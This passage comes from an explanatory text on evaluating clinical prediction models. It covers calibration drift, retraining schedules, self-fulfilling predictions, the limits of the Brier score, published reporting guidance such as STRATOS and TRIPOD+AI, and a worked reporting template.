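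In several recent studies, calibration drifted more than discrimination. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Its model estimates each child's probability of admission, and the hospital can add up these probabilities to forecast how many beds it will need that day. A version trained once and never updated had an AUC of 0.852 in 2019 and 0.799 in 2024. Over the same period, the average error of its bed forecasts rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds a day, at a hospital with about 38 admissions a day. Most of the change came after early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia.

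Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys, up to 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four. (Students reported attempts from the past year, so the score identifies them rather than predicting future ones.)

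Ma and colleagues also separated changes in the students' answers from changes in the relation between answers and attempts. In three surveys, one of these changes raised the expected attempt rate and the other lowered it. Because such changes can offset each other, a steady event rate is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

Models don't always drift, though. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Simon and colleagues in which the discrimination and calibration of suicide risk models stayed stable over about 13 million later visits, and rebuilding the models every year brought no consistent gain.

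### How often to update

Williams and colleagues simulated several schedules over five years:

| Retraining | Mean AUC | Mean error, beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

A hospital that tracked only the AUC would see no difference between retraining weekly and retraining every three years, although the bed forecasts were more than twice as bad with the longer interval. Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly and took a quarter of the computation. The study didn't test whether recalibrating the old model would have worked as well as retraining it.

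How a model is updated matters more when the new dataset is small. Ma and colleagues compared updates that used between 250 and 4,000 students from each new survey. With 250 students, of whom roughly 25 had attempted suicide, refitting all the coefficients lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and worsened the Brier score by about 0.005. An intercept shift beat refitting in all 50 repetitions, but 250 students weren't enough for reliable calibration. With 1,000 students, the intercept shift met the study's calibration standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000, in 92% to 100%.

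Updating a model on a fixed schedule wastes effort in years when little changes and may be too slow when something changes suddenly. The alternative is to update when monitoring detects a problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) applied this approach to three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023. The mortality model needed two updates in ten years, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Updating kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy.

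### When predictions change the outcome

Everything above assumes that the model's predictions don't affect outcomes. Once doctors act on those predictions, they change the outcomes that evaluators later use to score the model.

Suppose the first hospital starts treating the 400 patients in recalibrated model B's high-risk group, who were previously untreated, and the treatment halves their risk. Their event rate drops from 42.5% to 21.25%, which prevents 85 events. But the model has deteriorated by the usual measures. Its AUC falls from 0.781 to 0.692, it overestimates the risk of everyone in the high-risk group, and its Brier score of 0.114 is worse than the new null score of 0.102.

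An evaluator might then recalibrate B to predict 21% for these patients. Doctors using a treatment threshold of 25% would then stop treating the high-risk group, and the 85 events that treatment had prevented would occur. The recalibrated prediction is correct for patients who receive the treatment, but the doctor needs the risk *without* treatment to decide whether to give it.

The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients predicted to do well, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws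 treatment from the patients who benefit most.

Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients with each type of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model in use, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
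| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Deaths within six months | 90 | 110 | 110 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC and the Brier score both improve. The null score stays at 0.2475, so prevalence doesn't explain the improvement. The only warning is that patients with fast-growing tumours survive less often than predicted. Recalibration removes that warning, and the model then looks better on every measure than it did before the hospital used it.

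van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies about patients in a simple setting. There are two groups of patients, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and it now treats only one group.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
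| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |

A rising AUC is therefore a good sign in half of the cases in the table and a bad sign in the other half. The table applies only if the mix of patients stays the same, so it is more useful for investigating a model already in use than for planning a new one.

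They also prove that, in the same setting, if a model is calibrated on the historical data and stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then for each group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or the change had no effect on the outcome. Such a model is useless for improving that outcome. It may even be harmful, because patients who receive a treatment that doesn't work still suffer its side effects.

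The proof covers only two groups and one treatment decision. With more varied patients, a model could stay calibrated because treatment helped some people and hurt others with the same predicted risk. But the result undermines the common assumption that a model is working well if it stays calibrated after installation, since it may stay calibrated because doctors are ignoring it.

Acting on a prediction can also change what gets recorded. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so appear correct. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and the old version had already been sending alerts. But the second reason suggests only that the new version added little to the problem, since the old version's alerts may already have influenced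 the recorded rates.

### What monitoring can detect

A hospital can track the average prediction, the number of alerts and the share of missing inputs from the first day, without waiting for outcomes. A sudden jump may mean that a laboratory has changed its units or that the hospital is admitting different patients, though it doesn't show whether the predictions are wrong.

A large calibration error soon becomes obvious once outcomes are available. At the clinic where the event was rarer, the recalibrated model B would predict about 54 events in the first 300 patients and about 30 would occur, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Smaller errors and errors in subgroups take longer to find.

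Monitoring predictions against outcomes can't show why they disagree. If B's high-risk patients have half the predicted number of events, the population may have changed, the records may be incomplete, or the treatment may be working. Recalibration is the right response only if the population has changed. Before updating the model, the hospital should check who received treatment and whether that has changed since the model was built.

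Monitoring patients' health directly also helps. In the radiotherapy example, comparing deaths before and after installation would reveal the 20 extra deaths that the AUC and Brier score did not show. However, a new drug or a bad flu season could produce a similar difference, so such a comparison is weak evidence of the model's effect.

### When a trial is needed

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which chance decides which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model. Comparing their patients' outcomes then measures the effect of using it. Randomizing caregivers instead of patients makes sense because a doctor who has seen the predictions for some patients may treat the others differently too. If the model also runs silently for the control group, the hospital can check its calibration under the old treatment policy at the same time.

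Such trials are feasible. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a cluster trial of sepsis alerts in a Thai hospital, with 574 patients in the analysis. The alerts increased the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. In another randomized study, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. That study tested the flag and the message together, so it doesn't show the effect of the predictions alone.

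Evidence without randomization is harder to interpret. Across five hospitals using a different sepsis system, TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly, and they may have done so for patients who were easier to save. The study of Epic's second version wasn't designed to measure effects on mortality, so its AUC of up to 0.92 doesn't show that the alerts save lives.

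Not every model needs a trial. The Perth model forecasts the number of beds needed and isn't meant to influence which children doctors admit, so using it shouldn't change admissions much, and comparing its forecasts with admissions is a fair test. The case for a trial is strongest when a model will change who gets treated and nobody knows how much those patients gain from treatment. That includes any plan to withhold an existing treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, because they may then do badly for lack of treatment, which would make the predictions look correct and seem to justify the plan.

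## Reading and reporting an evaluation

Clinical papers often cite a low Brier score as evidence of good calibration. A reader can check such a claim using the numbers of patients and events, which nearly every paper reports. Three papers from February and March 2026 show how.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSO regression-derived first-trimester (9–14⁺⁶ weeks) risk stratification model for gestational diabetes mellitus*, predict early in pregnancy whether a woman will develop gestational diabetes, and call their model's calibration excellent, citing low Brier scores and calibration slopes near 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for early detection of Escherichia coli urinary tract infections*, predict whether *E. coli* or another bacterium caused a urinary infection. Elay and Güven (2026), in *Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After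 In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, predict death within 30 days. The last two papers both cite the Brier score in calling calibration acceptable.

| | Diabetes, training | Diabetes, validation | Urinary infection | Cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,274 | 544 | 93 | 176 |
| Events | 192 | 67 | 48 | 119 |
| Prevalence | 15.1% | 12.3% | 51.6% | 67.6% |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.098 | 0.233 | 0.186 |
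| Null score | 0.128 | 0.108 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.66 | 0.827 |

The diabetes model has the lowest Brier scores mainly because diabetes was the rarest of the three events. The cardiac arrest model improves the most over its null score.

### Gestational diabetes

The diabetes model's scaled Brier score was slightly worse in the validation data than in the training data. Its unscaled Brier score improved, falling from 0.112 to 0.098, but the null score fell further because a smaller share of the women in the validation data had diabetes.

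In the validation data, the model's Brier score is 0.010 lower than the null score, and this difference equals its resolution minus its miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model with a resolution of 0.010 would have the same Brier score, 0.098, as a model with a resolution of 0.020 that put every woman's risk ten percentage points too high.

The calibration slopes are better evidence, but only the validation slope is informative, because an ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of 1 on its training data. The validation slope was 1.03, which is reassuring, though 67 events are too few to estimate it well. Wang and colleagues call the deviations minimal, but the largest gap between predicted and observed risk was 21 percentage points. That is a lot when the prevalence is 12%, even if few women had risks in that range.

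The abstract also reports a positive predictive value of 92.3%, but the counts show that this is the share of unflagged women who didn't have diabetes. The calculation treated women without diabetes as the positives. The correct positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who had diabetes, is 26%. The model may still be useful. In the validation data, with a cut-off of 12.3%, the event rate was 21% among flagged women and 6% among the others, so at that threshold using the model was better than treating everyone or treating no one.

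### Urinary infection

The 95% interval for the urinary infection model's Brier score is 0.210 to 0.255, which includes the null score of 0.250. The data therefore don't show whether the model's probabilities are any better than giving every patient a probability of 52%. This kind of overlap can mislead when chance moves both scores together, but here the null score barely moves, because at a prevalence near 50% the null model's squared error is close to 0.25 for every patient.

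The AUC's interval is 0.54 to 0.77, so the model probably ranks patients better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report a calibration slope of 1.13 without an interval. With 93 patients and predictions this close together, a rough interval would run from 0.2 to 2, so the predicted risks could be far too extreme or far too modest. The calibration may be "acceptable", but this sample can't establish that.

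### Cardiac arrest

Elay and Güven calculated the null score and reported a 15% improvement on it, which the other two papers didn't do. They still cite the raw score of 0.186 as evidence of acceptable calibration, though their AUC suggests otherwise.

An AUC sets a minimum for resolution. By the earlier formula, a given AUC requires the event rates of two random patients to differ by at least 4d(1 − d) × (AUC − ½) on average. For a given average difference, the variance is smallest when the rates are evenly spread, and it then equals three-quarters of the squared difference. Therefore

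resolution ≥ 12 × (AUC − ½)² × (null score)².

For the cardiac arrest model, the discrimination term is at least 12 × 0.327² × 0.219² = 0.062. A calibrated model with this AUC should have a Brier score of 0.157 or lower. The actual score is 0.186, so the miscalibration term is at least 0.029, equivalent to a typical error of 17 percentage points. The AUC and Brier score come from only 176 patients. If the true AUC were 0.760, the lower end of its interval, the same Brier score would imply a miscalibration term of at least 0.006, or a typical error of about 8 points.

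The same check shows no problem with the diabetes model, whose minimum resolution of 0.006 is below its gain of 0.010. For the urinary infection model, it gives a miscalibration of at least 0.002, which is too small to be meaningful in 93 patients.

Elay and Güven write that clinicians can take a predicted risk of 60% at face value. Their calibration plot has ten bins, and if these are equal in size, each contains about 18 patients. An observed death rate of 60% in such a bin has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 83%.

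The number of deaths is also inconsistent. The paper reports 526 deaths among all 883 patients but 538 among the 880 who remained after three exclusions. It also describes a stratified split, which should give nearly equal death rates in the training and test data, but the rates were 59.5% and 67.6%. Until somebody explains these figures, the performance results deserve little weight.

### Five misconceptions

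Hoessly's 2025 paper on the Brier score lists five common misconceptions and tests them by simulation. Hoessly drew true risks from known distributions, generated outcomes, and scored both the true risks and distorted versions of them. Two of the distributions came from models of osteoporosis (prevalence 7%) and smoking (26%) in an American health survey.

| Misconception | Counterexample |
|---|---|
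| A perfect model scores 0 | True risks spread evenly from 0 to 100% score about 0.167 |
| The model with the lower score is better | Osteoporosis risks with 10 points added score 0.064, while the true smoking risks score 0.168 |
| A low score means good calibration | The same distorted osteoporosis risks average 17%, against a prevalence of 7% |
| A score near the null score means a useless model | The true osteoporosis risks beat the null score by only 0.011 |
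| Reasonable predictions can't score worse than the null score | With 300 patients and true risks spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the true risks did so in 6% of samples |

A score of exactly 0 suggests that information about the outcome has leaked into the predictors, because it requires every prediction to be 0% or 100% and correct.

The third misconception underlies the claims in the three papers. A constant error of 0.1 in the predicted risks adds only 0.01 to the expected score, yet for osteoporosis, adding 0.1 to every prediction more than doubles the average predicted risk. The direction of the errors does not affect the expected score. When the true risks were evenly spread, adding 0.1 to every prediction gave a score of 0.176. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 gave the same score, although the average prediction was then correct.

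Scaling helps with some of this, but it doesn't make scores from different patient populations comparable. Hoessly simulated two populations that both had a prevalence of 50% and therefore the same null score. In one, the true risks were evenly spread, and predictions with errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179. In the other, the true risks lay closer to 50%, and perfect predictions scored 0.200. The worse predictions had the better score because the outcomes in their population were easier to predict.

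Even in the same patients, the Brier score may rank predictions differently than a doctor would. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.100, which is better than the 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. Many doctors would prefer the 25%, since they would at least know that the event could happen.

The fifth misconception matters because small studies are common. Hoessly cites a review in which a quarter of clinical prediction studies had 353 patients or fewer. A slightly negative scaled score in a study of that size is weak evidence against a model.

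### What the STRATOS group recommends

The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues came from STRATOS, an international initiative that publishes advice on statistical methods. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in December 2025. It lists four results as essential to report:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which the 2024 version specifies should be smoothed
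- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event.

The last plot shows how many patients the model leaves in doubt. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the risks of women with malignant tumours were spread from moderate to high, a difference that the AUC of 0.91 doesn't show.

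Authors can report sensitivity and specificity, or the event rates among high-risk and low-risk patients, alongside the four but not instead of them. Van Calster and colleagues also reject any general AUC cut-off for calling a model useful. For calibration, they say the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope can be enough when the evaluation uses the population that supplied the development data.

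Van Calster and colleagues leave the Brier and log scores off the list even though both are strictly proper. They argue that these scores are often less informative than separate measures because they mix discrimination with calibration, and that their values have no intuitive meaning. Separate measures also show whether to look for new predictors or to recalibrate.

### The case for reporting the split

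The first objection applies to the total score but not to its components. Splitting the score measures calibration and discrimination separately, as a calibration plot and an AUC do, but it puts both in the same units. Suppose a fix to a model improves the calibration curve but lowers the AUC by 0.01. Those two results don't show whether the predictions improved overall. If the miscalibration term fell by 0.004 and the resolution term by 0.001, the predictions did improve overall, at least with the Brier score's weights.

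*Calibration in Context* argues against judging recalibration by calibration error alone, using the example of the image classifiers that histogram binning damaged. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado likewise recommend starting with a split instead of a single score. They would then recalibrate on separate data to reduce miscalibration, and use better predictors or a better type of model if most of the avoidable loss is grouping loss. Van Calster and colleagues give similar advice based on different measurements.

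The second objection is harder to answer. "Resolution 0.034" means little to a doctor, whereas an AUC has a simple interpretation. The miscalibration term also doesn't show the direction of the error, and both terms depend on the estimation method. Dimitriadis and Puke note that researchers routinely read a miscalibration term of zero as perfect calibration, but a zero from the pair's own straight-line method can't establish that.

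Although their recommendations differ, both sides reject a bare Brier score as evidence of calibration and accept proper overall scores for comparing models in the same patients. Van Calster and colleagues say these scores become more interesting for choosing between models, and Hoessly agrees. All of them warn against comparing scores from different populations. Splitting a score doesn't replace net benefit, since Assel and colleagues' examples show that a model with a better Brier score can lead to worse treatment decisions.

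It makes sense to report the four STRATOS items for every model, and to add the score's split into calibration and discrimination when comparing models or testing a repair. The split takes one extra line in a table, and the paper should name the method used to estimate it.

### Checklists for authors and reviewers

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a 27-item checklist for writing a paper about a prediction model. The checklist replaces a 2015 version and applies to both regression and machine learning. Authors should state which measures and plots they used for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, explain why they chose them, and describe any recalibration. According to the glossary, a smoothed curve is the best way to assess calibration.

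A paper can follow a reporting checklist and still describe a poor study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the study itself, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. These include whether the evaluation used appropriate measures, such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit, whether the sample was large enough, whether test data leaked into training, and whether anyone balanced the classes in the test data. If developers balanced the classes in the training data, reviewers should check that they recalibrated the model afterwards.

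Moons and colleagues class the Brier score as a measure of overall accuracy, and the calibration plot and slope as measures of calibration. By that classification, all three papers were wrong to cite the Brier score as evidence of calibration. The diabetes and cardiac arrest papers did include an AUC, a calibration plot and a decision curve, so they covered the recommended types of measure. The urinary infection paper had no measure of clinical utility, and its sample was too small. Each paper tested its model on a random subset of one hospital's patients, so none shows how the model would perform elsewhere.

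### A reporting template

Model B's Brier score of 0.170 is lower than the scores in the urinary infection and cardiac arrest papers. An author who followed those papers could call B's calibration acceptable, although B predicts twice as many events as occur. The template below makes this overprediction hard to miss. It assumes that the 1,000 patients came from a new hospital and that doctors' thresholds range from 15% to 50%. For a model with more than two predicted risks, the report would need a smoothed calibration curve instead of the two event rates, and a plot of the risk distributions.

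| Item | Model B (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Type of evaluation | External validation, one hospital |
| Patients, events, prevalence | 1,000, 200, 20% |
| AUC | 0.781 (0.752 to 0.811) |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Calibration intercept | −1.25 (−1.42 to −1.08) |
| Calibration slope | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.37) |
| Event rate at a predicted risk of 20% | 5.0% (3.5% to 7.0%) |
| Event rate at a predicted risk of 70% | 42.5% (37.7% to 47.4%) |
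| Predicted risks, patients with the event | 15% of them at 20%, 85% at 70% |
| Predicted risks, patients without the event | 71% of them at 20%, 29% at 70% |
| Net benefit at 15% | 0.059 (treat everyone 0.059, treat no one 0) |
| Net benefit at 25% | 0.093 (treat everyone −0.067, treat no one 0) |
| Net benefit at 50% | −0.060 (treat everyone −0.600, treat no one 0) |
| Brier score, null score, scaled score | 0.170, 0.160, −0.06 |
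| Miscalibration term | 0.044 (0.033 to 0.055) |
| Resolution term | 0.034 (0.024 to 0.043) |
| Method for the split | Patients grouped by identical predicted risk |
| Calibration in subgroups | Not examined |
| Recalibration | None before this evaluation |
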